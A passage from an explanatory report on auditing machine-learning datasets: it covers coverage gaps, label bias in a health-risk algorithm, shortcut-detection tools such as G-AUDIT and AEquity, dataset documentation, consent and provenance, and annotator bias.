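The program can skip many of these because adding a condition never makes a group larger. If a dataset has too few women over 70, it must also have too few widowed women over 70. The program therefore reports a group only if it has too few records and every group one step broader has enough. In one of the paper's examples, three yes-or-no attributes give 27 patterns. Nobody in the dataset has the first attribute, so the nine patterns that require it are empty, but the program reports only the broadest of them.

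Asudeh and colleagues give three ways to search for gaps, meaning groups with too few records. The first starts with the whole dataset and adds one condition at a time, going no further once a group's count falls below the minimum. The second starts with the most specific groups and adds up their counts to get the counts for broader ones. The third adds conditions until it finds a gap, then removes conditions to reach the broadest group that is still a gap. It can then skip the broader groups that contain that gap and the narrower groups within it. No method can be fast on every dataset, because the number of broadest gaps can grow exponentially with the number of attributes.

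The search covered records of 6,889 people from the American criminal justice system, published by the news organisation ProPublica. Each category of sex, age, race and marital status met the minimum of ten people on its own, but combinations of categories had 65 gaps, 19 of which involved only two attributes. The dataset had only two widowed Hispanic people, both of whom had offended several times, so a model that relied on their records could rate every widowed Hispanic person as likely to reoffend.

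Someone who knows the subject then has to review the list, because some combinations are impossible and others don't matter. A second program plans the data collection by repeatedly picking the combination of attributes that would help fill the most gaps at once, until it has addressed every gap.

Filling every gap is rarely practical. With a minimum of 50 listings per combination of attribute values, a search of 1,000 Airbnb listings with 13 attributes found several thousand gaps. Fewer than 40 of these involved exactly two attributes, and only one involved a single attribute. Asudeh and colleagues suggest filling only the gaps that involve up to a chosen number of attributes, such as two.

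### The city with a minimum of 400

Suppose an auditor in the invented city sets the minimum at 400 records. Groups A and B pass easily, and C needs another 200. Restoring the city's proportions would have taken more than 2,800 new records. With 400 records, C would make up 2% of the dataset, well below its 5% share of the city's population, but an auditor who wants coverage would accept that.

The gaps in C can be larger when it is split by sex. If the original 200 records came from 140 men and 60 women, and the new ones arrive in the same ratio, C as a whole passes with 400, but neither the 280 men nor the 120 women pass as separate groups. The developer needs records from another 120 men and 280 women, which brings the total to 600 new records instead of 200. The first search would not have listed these two gaps because it reports only the broadest one.

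A perfect miniature of the city with 20,000 records would have about 500 men and 500 women from C, enough to pass. If the auditor split each sex into three equal age bands, each of the six cells would have about 167 people and fail. A miniature would need 48,000 records to put 400 people in each cell. A developer who recruited the missing people directly could reach 400 per cell by adding 2,200 records to the original dataset.

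### How many records are enough

For a test set, the auditor can derive the minimum from the precision that the test needs. If a model is wrong about a fraction e of a group, and the test has n people chosen at random from that group, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(e(1 − e)/n)

With an error rate of 10%, a sample of 400 people gives a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, and a sample of 30 gives about 11. If the auditor compares two groups of 400, the margin of error on the difference is about 4 points, so a smaller accuracy gap could easily be due to chance.

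Asudeh and colleagues mention a rule of thumb of about 30 records and advice from survey research to have 20 to 50 people in each minor subgroup. These numbers seem too low for a test set. A model that made no mistakes on 30 people could still have a true error rate of almost 10%.

No comparable formula exists for training data, because the number of records needed depends on the task, the model and how much the group differs from everyone else. A developer can add records from the group in steps and watch for the point where accuracy stops improving. When Asudeh and colleagues did this for Hispanic women in ProPublica's data, the improvement slowed at around 40 records. They tested on only 20 women, so one changed prediction moved the accuracy by 5 percentage points. The model was also simple, with four attributes, and a face classifier may need far more examples. Larger experiments that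 vary a group's share are a better guide than a universal minimum.

### Who chooses the groups, and what they hide

An audit can find gaps only in groups that someone has defined. The makers of IJB-A tried to include people from many places, but the dataset has only 22 darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru's categories are also coarse. They used two sexes because the software they tested did, and they merged six skin types into two. Three of the six types cover people who might be seen as white, and the other three cover most of the world's population.

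Defenders of coverage can answer that every comparison between groups, including a comparison with the census, requires a list of groups. An auditor can publish the list with a reason for each entry, such as camera settings that favour lighter skin, so that people who think their group is missing can object. But it is difficult to object without knowing who the system is for. Nayeem and Rafiei examined the documentation of 16 benchmarks and image collections and found no checkable definition of the users the results were supposed to represent.

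A group can also have plenty of records that are too similar. Basu and colleagues measured how varied each country's pictures were with the Vendi score, which applies entropy to the similarities between images to give an effective number of distinct ones. Norway had more pictures than Mexico but less variety, because so many of Norway's showed mountains, scenery and bridges. Across countries, the rank correlation between the number of pictures and their variety was only 0.54 in the largest collection.

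Labels can hide differences too. Dollar Street files a straw mat under "bed". *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) relabels such items with both their ordinary name and their function. A model could be trained on hundreds of examples of beds in poor homes and still fail to recognize straw mats if nearly all the examples had frames and mattresses.

One remedy is to measure variety within each group and split the groups that vary most, but this raises the number of records needed, as it did for group C, and the measurement may be biased. Basu and colleagues judged similarity with CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions from the web. Richards and colleagues found that CLIP models recognised objects in African homes less accurately than in European ones, so its similarity scores may understate the variety in the places with the fewest pictures.

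## The case for testing what a model would learn from the data

An auditor who only counts records would be satisfied with 400 from group C even if all 400 had the wrong label. Auditors who distrust head counts worry that a label can mean different things for different groups, and that a shortcut can let a model predict the label without learning anything about the illness. A model can learn the wrong thing from a dataset with either fault, even if the dataset matches the census exactly. Collecting more records from a neglected group may not help, because the new records are likely to have the same fault.

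### Cost as a label for need

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. These programmes are expensive, so hospitals use software to predict which patients need them most. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used products. Outsiders can rarely examine how these products work, but this team had the inputs, the scores, and the patients' later costs and health.

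The study covered insured primary-care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as white. The software used a year of each patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, to produce a risk score for the following year. The hospital automatically earmarked patients above the 97th percentile for its programme and asked the doctors of those above the 55th percentile to consider enrolling them.

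At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, anaemia and kidney function than white patients with the same scores. These measurements help confirm the difference in health because a count of diagnoses depends partly on who gets to see a doctor.

The bias came from the label, because the developers had trained the software to predict how much a patient would cost. Its predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so predicting cost accurately meant underestimating Black patients' need for care. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, lower trust in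 the health system and doctors' attitudes all reduced the care that Black patients received.

Black patients made up about 12% of the sample and 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile, so a head count could easily have suggested that the software favoured them. To estimate the share without the bias, the researchers ran a simulation that replaced healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients on either side were equally ill. The share of Black patients above the threshold rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

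That well-known figure comes from swapping patients, not from training a model on a better label. The researchers tested labels in a separate experiment, training three models on two-thirds of the data and evaluating them on the rest. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

| Label used in training | Black patients' share of the top 3% | Share of all costs captured | Share of all active chronic conditions captured |
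|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The effect was smaller than in the simulation, probably because the simulation swapped patients based on their actual illnesses, which a model can only predict.

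Doctors did little to correct the scores. Black patients made up 19.2% of the people who joined the programme. Picking patients at random from those with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and picking the ones with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%.

The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. Some improvement was expected, since the new label and the measure of bias both drew on patients' health. Still, the manufacturer used the same patients, inputs and training method.

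Labels in other fields have similar problems. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that police data measure recorded crime, which depends on how closely officers watch a neighbourhood. *Label leakage unmasked* (2026) examines autism datasets whose label is the result of a screening questionnaire, not a diagnosis. A model given the questionnaire's answers can score well just by recomputing the result.

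### Two hospitals and a shortcut

Early in the twentieth century, a horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof, but was responding to its handler's body language. ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) compares the horse to a model that predicted people's gender from photographs of their eyes and relied mainly on mascara. The article also describes a skin-cancer dataset from two clinics that used different cameras. One clinic mostly treated high-risk patients and the other was a general practice, so a model could learn to associate a camera with cancer. One of the clinics also regularly put a ruler next to the lesion.

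A small invented dataset shows why a head count misses what a model would learn from the data. Two hospitals, Northside and Southside, supply 2,000 scans for a model that will be used on a population that is half women and half men.

| | Cancer | No cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Northside | 800 (400 women, 400 men) | 200 (100 women, 100 men) |
| Southside | 200 (100 women, 100 men) | 800 (400 women, 400 men) |

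The dataset has 1,000 women and 1,000 men, and half of each group has cancer. It has reflection and, by most standards, coverage. But a model that answered "cancer" whenever it recognised Northside's scanner would be right 80% of the time. It would get the same score on a test set split off at random, with no accuracy gap between women and men. If a screening clinic where 5% of patients had cancer then bought the same type of scanner, the model would diagnose cancer in every patient there and be wrong for 95% of them.

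### Measuring utility and detectability

G-AUDIT is a method for finding such attributes before training the model. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration developed it, and *npj Digital Medicine* published it in 2026. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works. For the method to work, every record needs an input (such as a scan), a label, and attributes such as the hospital, the patient's sex or the size of the image.

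The auditor first measures each attribute's utility, meaning how far it predicts the label:

utility = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

H(Y) is the entropy of the label, or how uncertain it is, and H(Y | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. In the example, cancer is as common as no cancer, so H(Y) is 1 bit. Knowing the hospital reduces the uncertainty to 0.72 bits, which gives the hospital a utility of 0.28. Knowing the patient's sex reduces it by nothing. (G-AUDIT also adjusts for chance, because an attribute with many categories can seem informative by luck.)

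A model usually receives only the scan, so it can exploit the hospital only if the hospital can be inferred from the scan. To measure this detectability, the auditor trains a separate model to predict the attribute from the input. The auditor divides the dataset into several parts, trains on all but one, and collects predictions for the part left out. Repeating this for each part produces a prediction for every record from a model that was not trained on that record. Detectability is how much information these predictions carry about the true attribute.

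Northside has most of the cancers, so the guessing model could pick "Northside" whenever a scan showed a tumour, even if the scanners left no trace in the images. To limit this, the auditor trains one guessing model on the cancer scans and another on the rest. Drenkow and colleagues do this when the illness affects the input, as a tumour affects a scan.

They don't split the records when the facts in the input affect the outcome, as vital signs may affect whether a patient dies. Splitting by outcome could then create a false link. Suppose injuries and disease are unrelated in general, but both can kill. Among patients who died, those without injuries are more likely to have had a disease, so a model could seem to detect injuries from signs of disease.

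G-AUDIT keeps the two measures separate. The auditor plots every attribute by utility and detectability, and investigates those that are high on both. In the example, the auditor would investigate the hospital if the scanners left a recognisable trace. Sex would not need investigating, however easily a model could detect it, because it has no utility.

There is no fixed threshold for concern because the values are hard to compare between datasets. As an optional step, the auditor can estimate how much damage an attribute could do. The auditor adds an artificial mark, such as a watermark, to the inputs and makes it agree with the label often enough to have the same utility as the real attribute. The auditor then trains a model on the marked data and tests it on one set where the mark is as helpful as before and another where it always indicates the wrong label. The difference in performance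 gives a rough estimate of the worst-case damage.

Drenkow and colleagues report it as a change in AUC, which is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the condition above one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

### What G-AUDIT found in medical data

Drenkow and colleagues first tried the method on ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 training images of skin lesions, with malignant or benign as the label.

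| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and dimensions of the image were the most suspect attributes, probably because they reveal which camera or clinic took the picture. The researchers had resized every image to the same dimensions before the audit, so the original size must have left other traces. The test with the artificial mark showed that a fully detectable attribute with a utility of only about 0.05 could reduce the AUC by about 0.2.

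Skin colour had no measurable utility, so it was not a likely shortcut. A classifier trained on the images could still fail more often on darker skin because there were too few examples of it, and G-AUDIT does not test for that.

The second dataset had 5,201 passages from clinical notes at Johns Hopkins. Models had to judge whether a phrase stigmatised the patient in three separate tasks, which covered credibility and obstinacy, compliance with treatment, and appearance and demeanour. In the compliance and appearance tasks, the clinical specialty had more utility than the patient's race or sex. Results could still be unequal for patients, because specialties can have very different patients. The obstetrics and gynaecology patients were all female, and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black. In the credibility task, all three attributes had low utility, although sex was easier to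 detect than any attribute in the other tasks.

The third dataset had 34,386 intensive care records, with death as the label. Many of the most detectable attributes indicated that a value was missing, such as a temperature reading. A missing test result can be a shortcut because hospitals differ in which tests they order and for whom. Ventilator use and treatment with drugs such as dopamine were also highly detectable. The worst-case loss for some attributes was again as much as 0.2.

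Drenkow and colleagues compared how easily attributes could be detected in the data with how easily they could be recovered from the internal representation of a model they had trained to predict deaths. Attributes that were easy to detect were generally easy to recover, with rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.92 across six types of guessing model. This is good evidence that the trained model had learned the attributes, but weaker evidence that it relied on them.

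### AEquity

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) presents AEquity, a tool developed at Mount Sinai in New York that estimates how hard each group's records are to learn from. The auditor takes a small sample, balanced between the groups, and trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses records and then reconstructs them. As the number of training records grows, the reconstruction error falls and then levels off. AEquity uses the curvature of the error curve to estimate the sample size at which this happens, and reports that size as a base-2 logarithm, so a difference of 1 between two groups means that one needs twice as many records as the other.

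If two groups have very different values for the same label, the label may mean different things for them, and the auditor can look for a label with a smaller difference. To plan data collection, the auditor also calculates a value for the groups combined. If the combined records are easier to learn from than either group's records alone, the developer should collect equal numbers from each group. If combining them makes learning harder, the developer should favour the group with the higher value.

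Gulamali and colleagues tested AEquity on 1,024 patients from the data Obermeyer's team had released. Among high-risk patients, the difference between Black and white patients was 0.47 when total cost was the label, meaning one group needed about 1.4 times as many records as the other. When the label was the number of chronic conditions, the difference could not be distinguished from zero. AEquity therefore pointed to the label that Obermeyer and colleagues had preferred. But a label can be equally easy to learn for both groups and still measure the wrong thing, so this result is only a reason to look more closely.

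The researchers also used AEquity to decide which chest X-rays to add to a training set. For nine diagnostic findings, the difference in AUC between Black and white patients shrank by 29.0% to 96.5%. The table gives the results for four of them.

| Finding | AUC for white patients | AUC for Black patients | Reported reduction in the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | 0.69 → 0.70 | 0.64 → 0.69 | 90.6% |
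| Pneumothorax (air around the lung) | 0.73 → 0.73 | 0.68 → 0.70 | 49.4% |
| Pneumonia | 0.67 → 0.65 | 0.64 → 0.64 | 59.5% |
| Consolidation (filled air spaces) | 0.67 → 0.63 | 0.65 → 0.61 | 29.0% |

For atelectasis, the model improved greatly for Black patients and did not get worse for white patients, which is the result one would hope for. For pneumonia, the difference shrank because the model got worse for white patients. For consolidation, the model got worse for both groups, so reporting only the percentage would have been misleading.

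Results with a larger model, a vision transformer, were also mixed. For four of the nine findings, AEquity recommended keeping the dataset's existing mix of patients, so nothing changed. For the other five, the AUC for Black patients rose in three and fell in two. The confidence intervals before and after overlapped except for pneumonia, where the AUC rose, and atelectasis, where it fell.

In another test, the researchers predicted deaths among 47,261 participants in a US health survey and reduced the racial difference in AUC by up to 80%. They did this partly by predicting deaths within five years instead of one, so some of the improvement may come from predicting a different outcome. They also collected more data from Black participants, although the tool's rule gives priority to the group with the higher value, and the published values were 6.6 for Black participants and 7.0 for white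 participants.

### Hidden attributes and untested suspicions

Critics object that these tools can examine only recorded attributes. If a dataset has no column for rulers, G-AUDIT cannot rank them. Drenkow and colleagues reply that an auditor can include any variable that might matter, not just patients' characteristics, and that the most suspect variables in their tests usually came from how the data were collected. A recorded attribute can also lead an auditor to an unrecorded one. Image height is harmless in itself, but an auditor who traced it to a particular clinic and looked at that clinic's photographs would soon notice the rulers. The audit would still miss a shortcut that is unrelated to every recorded attribute.

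Gulamali and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit. If AEquity found that one group's records were harder to learn from, an auditor might suspect that people in that group had more advanced disease because they had struggled to get care. The tool could not confirm this without data on access to care.

Auditors using either tool still need to question the label. G-AUDIT measures how attributes relate to the label as recorded, so it would probably have ranked race low in Obermeyer's data. Black patients cost $8,442 a year on average and white patients $7,540, despite the much larger difference in their health, so race would have been a weak predictor of cost. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias because they had diagnoses and laboratory results to compare with the scores. AEquity can compare several labels if somebody supplies them.

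Critics also say that these tools produce only hypotheses, and Drenkow and colleagues describe the results that way. An attribute can have high utility and detectability because it really causes the outcome, in which case a model should use it. Someone who knows the field has to decide, for example, whether ventilator use is a fair sign of how ill a patient is or mostly reflects one hospital's habits. Kusner and Loftus (2020) explain in *The long road to fairer algorithms* that the dataset alone generally cannot settle such questions, because different causal relationships can produce identical data. Researchers also need experiments and expert knowledge.

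Even so, a list of suspected problems is useful if the auditor can produce it early and with little work. Calculating utility requires no training. The auditor can also reuse much of the work on detectability when the same data get a new label, whereas someone auditing finished models has to start again with each one.

An auditor can then test for the suspected biases. *Systematic auditing is essential to debiasing machine learning in biology* (2021) sets out a procedure for doing this in programs that predict which proteins interact. Researchers test the original model on an independent dataset, then change the training data or the model and see whether its performance changes as they would expect if the bias were present.

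For the two hospitals, an auditor could train one model on 200 scans from each of the four cells, so that the hospital no longer predicted cancer. The auditor would train a second model on 800 scans in the original proportions, so that the amount of data couldn't explain any difference between the models, and then test both on patients from a third hospital. If the first model did clearly better, the second had probably relied on the shortcut.

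## The case for judging data by its sources and collection

An auditor can count groups, list gaps and look for shortcuts using only the dataset. Some auditors think these checks miss what matters most. Suppose the developer in the invented city wants 200 more photographs of people from group C. One supplier recruits and pays volunteers, and another sells arrest photographs from the police. Either purchase would bring group C up to 400 records and produce the same table of group shares. But the people the police arrest may differ from the rest of group C, the police probably photographed them all in the same room, and nobody asked their permission.

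Auditors who put provenance first have a statistical reason and a moral one. Meng's identity shows that the error in an estimate depends on how people came to be in the data, which nobody can work out from the data alone. The moral reason is that a developer may have no right to use a set of records, even if the records are accurate.

### Two lists of questions

Manufacturers of electronic components supply a data sheet with each part. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed that dataset makers do the same, and wrote questions for them under seven headings: motivation, composition, collection, cleaning and labelling, uses, distribution, and maintenance. Makers should read the questions before they collect any data, while they can still change their plans.

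The researchers tested drafts of the form with product teams at two large American technology companies. The teams tended to avoid the legal and ethical questions when they were in a separate section, so the researchers spread them through the rest of the form. On lawyers' advice, they also stopped asking whether a dataset complied with regulations and instead asked for the facts a reader would need to judge compliance.

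STANDING Together is a more specialised list for health data. Alderman, Palmer and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, describe how 194 people from 25 countries voted on drafts and a meeting of 26 people settled the final 29 recommendations. Eighteen cover what dataset makers should document. The other 11 are for developers, who should name in advance the groups a product might fail and report whether the data include them.

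### From purpose to withdrawal

An auditor can put these questions in roughly the order in which makers build a dataset, asking for evidence at each step.

An auditor first requests the original proposal, the name of the funder and any uses that the makers advised against. Data gathered for one purpose can mislead when a developer uses them for another. American insurers record claims to pay them, and Obermeyer's team showed that treating those bills as a measure of need can mislead. Alderman and colleagues add that clinical trials admit only patients who meet certain criteria, so trial records may differ systematically from those of ordinary patients with the same illness.

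To establish the sampling frame, the auditor needs the name of every clinic, list or website that supplied records, the dates of collection, and the rule for choosing records. A dataset from large city hospitals may include very few people from remote areas. If the makers combined older datasets, the auditor has to trace each one to the original source of its records. Makers often merge categories to make their sources compatible, and a group can then no longer be listed separately even though its members are still in the data.

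Recruitment also leaves records, including the invitation, the payment offered, and how many people were invited, refused or dropped out. These can show, for example, that a trial lost people with limited mobility because they could not get to the screening appointment. Gebru and colleagues ask whether people consented but not how many refused, which seems a serious omission. Without that number, an auditor cannot tell whether one in ten people refused or nine in ten did. A high refusal rate is a good reason to look for selection bias, though bias is possible even when few people refuse.

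Checking consent requires the exact wording of the consent form, because people may have agreed to a different use of their data. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025), in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, point out that the makers of Dollar Street, a collection of household photographs, obtained consent without naming AI development as a purpose. Xiang and colleagues also warn that many developers mistake a copyright licence for consent, although a photographer who licenses a picture cannot consent on behalf of the person in it.

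The auditor then asks which instruments produced each measurement, and whether they were the same for every group. Pulse oximeters, which estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood, tend to read too high on darker skin. A hospital's dataset could have the right number of dark-skinned patients and still record them as healthier than they were.

To check exclusions and cleaning, an auditor needs the raw data, the cleaning code, and a count of the records that each stage removed from each group. Alderman and colleagues mention researchers who delete patients' records because the patients don't fit a field with two genders. The auditor also needs to know why values are missing. Patients who cannot afford to travel to appointments will have more missing values, and a program that fills these in from other people's records may get them wrong.

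Auditing the labels requires a similar record of the labellers that shows who they were, what instructions and pay they received, and what each one answered before anyone merged the answers.

Finally, the auditor asks who has copies of the data and what happens when someone wants their data removed. Xiang and colleagues compared 27 image datasets with their own and found that the makers of seven had withdrawn them, usually without a clear explanation. Newer datasets can still contain data from withdrawn ones, so an auditor who checks only a dataset's current name may miss it.

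### How often anyone writes the answers down

Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025), in *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, looked for this kind of information on the download pages of 100 popular datasets, 25 from each of four public repositories.

| Information | Share of datasets with it |
|---|---|
| Tasks that people had already used the data for | 95% |
| Why the makers created the dataset | 57% |
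| How they collected the data | 53% |
| How they sampled, cleaned or labelled the data | 39% |
| When they collected the data | 19% |
| Who sampled, cleaned or labelled the data, and for what pay | 11% |
| Who collected the data, and for what pay | 8% |
| Whether people consented (38 datasets about people) | 5% |
| Uses to avoid | 2% |
| Ethical review | 1% |

The 5% for consent is two datasets out of 38. Some makers may have given the missing answers in a scientific paper, which Rondina and colleagues did not check, and the pages may have improved since the study first appeared in 2023. But developers often start from the download pages, which contained far more information about what others had done with the data than about where it came from.

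What a dataset's page documented depended partly on the repository. Every page at OpenML and the UC Irvine repository stated the licence, because both repositories had a field for it. At Hugging Face, 48% of pages did. A repository could add a field for consent with little effort, and might then get many more answers about it.

More recent evidence is no better. Heinke, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset documentation for responsible AI*, searched for completed documents in five formats, including datasheets. They found documents for 254 datasets, of which at most 18 were about health. Of 1,332 works that cited *Datasheets for Datasets* and that they could analyse, they found only 64 that contained or mentioned a completed datasheet. (The search could not see companies' internal documents, and it left out Hugging Face's own short form.)

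Completing one of these forms does not guarantee the right information, either. Heinke and colleagues broke the STANDING Together recommendations for documentation into 51 pieces of information. The best of the five formats, a health version of the datasheet, covers 29. Thirteen are missing from all five formats, including the dataset makers' competing interests and how the labelling might have introduced bias.

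The gaps exist partly because documentation takes so much work. Heinke and colleagues needed more than 15 people and over two months to complete the health form for a single diabetes dataset. They know of no career or funding rewards for this work, and documentation is still largely voluntary, although European law will require some of it for high-risk systems. Many of the questions can't be answered for text scraped from the web, because nobody recruited participants.

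A completed datasheet is only the dataset makers' own account of their data. Gebru and colleagues say they did not intend datasheets as proof of what a dataset contains. An auditor who wants proof has to see some of the underlying records, such as signed consent forms, payment logs and the list of deleted records.

### Two collections of faces

In 2019, the year after Gender Shades, IBM released a dataset called Diversity in Faces. Its researchers took about a million pictures from a public collection of photographs posted on Flickr, without asking the people in them. *Diversity in Faces* (2019) argues that age, gender and skin colour are not enough to describe how faces vary, so the researchers added measurements such as the distances between facial features, for a total of ten coding schemes. They applied these mostly with software, according to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022). The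 IBM team acknowledged that Flickr's users were a skewed group.

Other researchers soon got a better balance from the same source. *FairFace* (2019) first labelled 7,125 randomly chosen faces to estimate the mix of people in each country's photographs. It then adjusted how many photographs it took from each country so that white faces would not dominate. The dataset was smaller than IBM's but more balanced by race. An audit of group shares would have recorded a clear improvement, even though the people in the dataset had no more say than before.

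Sony AI, a research company owned by Sony, published its Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) in *Nature* in November 2025. To build it, outside companies recruited adults around the world, who submitted photographs of themselves and described their own ancestry, pronouns, skin tone and hair. The median payment was 12 times the local minimum wage for the time involved.

| | Diversity in Faces | FHIBE |
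|---|---|---|
| Source | Photographs posted on Flickr | Paid volunteers |
| Size | About 1 million images | 10,318 images of 1,981 people |
| Consent | None sought | A signed form naming the uses and risks |
| Age and gender or pronouns | Guesses by software and workers | Volunteers' own descriptions |
| Permitted use | Developing and testing face analysis | Testing and reducing bias, not general training |

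People pictured in FHIBE can withdraw at any time and keep their payment. Hutiri and Hoag (2025), in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*, explain that Sony then removes their pictures and tells everyone who downloaded the dataset to delete the old version. Sony cannot undo what others have already published or built with the data.

All this was expensive. Sony AI paid about $308,500 for 28,703 pictures and kept only 10,318, or about $30 for each one it published. Checking, legal work and software cost about another $450,000, and neither sum includes the 25 employees who worked on the project. At $30 a picture, a collection as large as IBM's would cost about $30 million.

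Good records also make it easy to see whom Sony AI left out. According to the datasheet, volunteers had to pass a short English test and own a fairly modern camera or phone. They could not live in mainland China, California, Illinois, Texas or Washington, presumably because of privacy laws there. Sony AI aimed for roughly equal numbers in 50 groups defined by age, pronouns and ancestry, but ended up with too few older people. About 45% of the pictures came from Africa and 4% from Europe. Hutiri and Hoag call the dataset "demographically balanced" in one answer and list these imbalances in another, so an auditor should read the whole datasheet.

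FHIBE is small for a test set that covers so many groups. Age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone together define 1,234 groups, and the median group has nine images. If a model were wrong on 10% of the images in a group that size, the margin of error would be about 20 percentage points. People in the pictures also tend to stand close to the camera and in the middle of the frame. Xiang and colleagues think this partly explains why models did better on FHIBE than on scraped test sets in many tasks.

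They tested models on eight tasks, such as finding faces and deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Older people, people with darker skin and people of African ancestry were more often in the groups with the worst results, but the pattern varied. One face detector did best on women with very light skin and Asian ancestry. Another did best on women with slightly darker skin and African ancestry. (The researchers recorded pronouns, which "women" stands for here.)

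The detailed descriptions helped the researchers look for causes. Programs that divide a face into its parts did worse on older people, largely because of grey or white facial hair. Programs that match two photographs did worse on women, which the researchers linked to women's more varied hairstyles. If they are right, a developer could train the program to cope with changes of hairstyle instead of collecting more photographs of women. These explanations rest on correlations, so a developer should test them before relying on them.

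### The people who write the labels

Labellers are also a sample, and an auditor can ask what population they represent. FHIBE used 296 annotators and 184 quality checkers. It links every annotation to an anonymous number for the annotator and, if they agreed, their age, pronouns and ancestry. Users can therefore check whether a result depends on who did the labelling.

Annotators' backgrounds probably matter little when they trace the outline of an arm, but can matter a lot when they judge whether a remark is offensive. For *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) asked Americans to rate online posts in two studies, the larger of which had 641 participants. More conservative raters, and those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to call anti-Black posts toxic and more likely to call posts in African American English toxic. A filter trained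 on their labels would let through insults to Black users and delete some of those users' ordinary conversation.

Hiring raters in proportion to the population may not solve this. Suppose that everyone in the invented city's group C finds a certain phrase insulting and nobody else does. Group C is 5% of the city, and the developer labels each post by a majority vote of three randomly chosen residents. The phrase is labeled "insulting" only if at least two of the three come from group C, which happens less than 1% of the time. The dataset therefore almost always treats group C's judgment as wrong, even though the raters are representative of the city. Keeping each rater's answer, or asking group C about remarks aimed at it, would preserve the information that the majority vote discards.

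The same problem affects chatbots, because developers train them partly on people's ratings of their replies. For the PRISM dataset, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, including samples matched to the British and American censuses. The participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the replies. The dataset links each rating to a profile of the person who gave it, and which models ranked highest depended partly on who was rating. The conversations were mostly in English, so PRISM provides little evidence about people who would use a chatbot in another language.

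Newer work suggests that recruiting varied raters is not enough if the replies they choose between are too similar. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied much more than the replies of 21 leading models. A rater who dislikes all the options can only pick the least bad one, and the dataset records that choice as a preference. An auditor should therefore ask to see the options raters were given as well as the list of raters.

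### Whether to be in the data at all

Developers have often been advised to find more people from neglected groups. Some critics answer that being in the data can harm those people. Chasalow and Levy retell a case from the historian Dan Bouk. In the 1880s, big American life insurers charged Black customers the same premiums as white customers for two-thirds of the benefit. They cited the 1870 census and other figures, which showed that Black Americans died younger. This was unsurprising so soon after slavery, but the insurers claimed that the difference would be permanent.

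Campaigners won laws against the practice in several Northern states, starting in 1884. They argued that death rates could change, and that equal treatment was a right whatever the rates were. Neither argument depended on the figures being wrong. A more complete count of Black Americans would not have helped them, and might have made the insurers' case look stronger.

Critics of face recognition similarly argue that if the police mostly use a system to watch one group, making it more accurate on that group's faces may just help them watch the group more effectively. Chasalow and Levy mention a 2019 workshop called "Please Don't Include Us" and warn that a drive for better data can distract people from asking whether anyone should build the system.

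Leaving people out of the data also harms them, often without their knowledge. Alderman and colleagues cite a program for detecting kidney injury that worked less well for women because its training data had too few of them. Gebru and colleagues point to drugs that turned out to be more dangerous or less effective for some groups, because earlier trials had not included enough of their members. Staying out of the data did not protect these patients, since doctors used the program or drugs on them anyway.

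The case for including a group in training data is strongest when the system offers its members something they want, such as a correct diagnosis, and will be used on them whether or not they supply data. It is weakest when the system's main purpose is to find, watch or exclude them. An auditor therefore needs to know what a system is for before calling a gap in its coverage a fault.

Even a useful system can put people at risk through the details it records. Alderman and colleagues note that in some countries a record of someone's sexual orientation could lead to prison or execution. They recommend publishing only group totals where individual records would endanger people, but an auditor then cannot check a model's errors person by person.

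Individual consent is not enough, because a model trained on data from volunteers also makes predictions about similar people who refused. Some Indigenous communities have responded with rules that give the community authority over data about its members. Under the STANDING Together recommendations, dataset makers should state whether they followed such rules where they apply.

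## Whether changing the mix of data closes accuracy gaps

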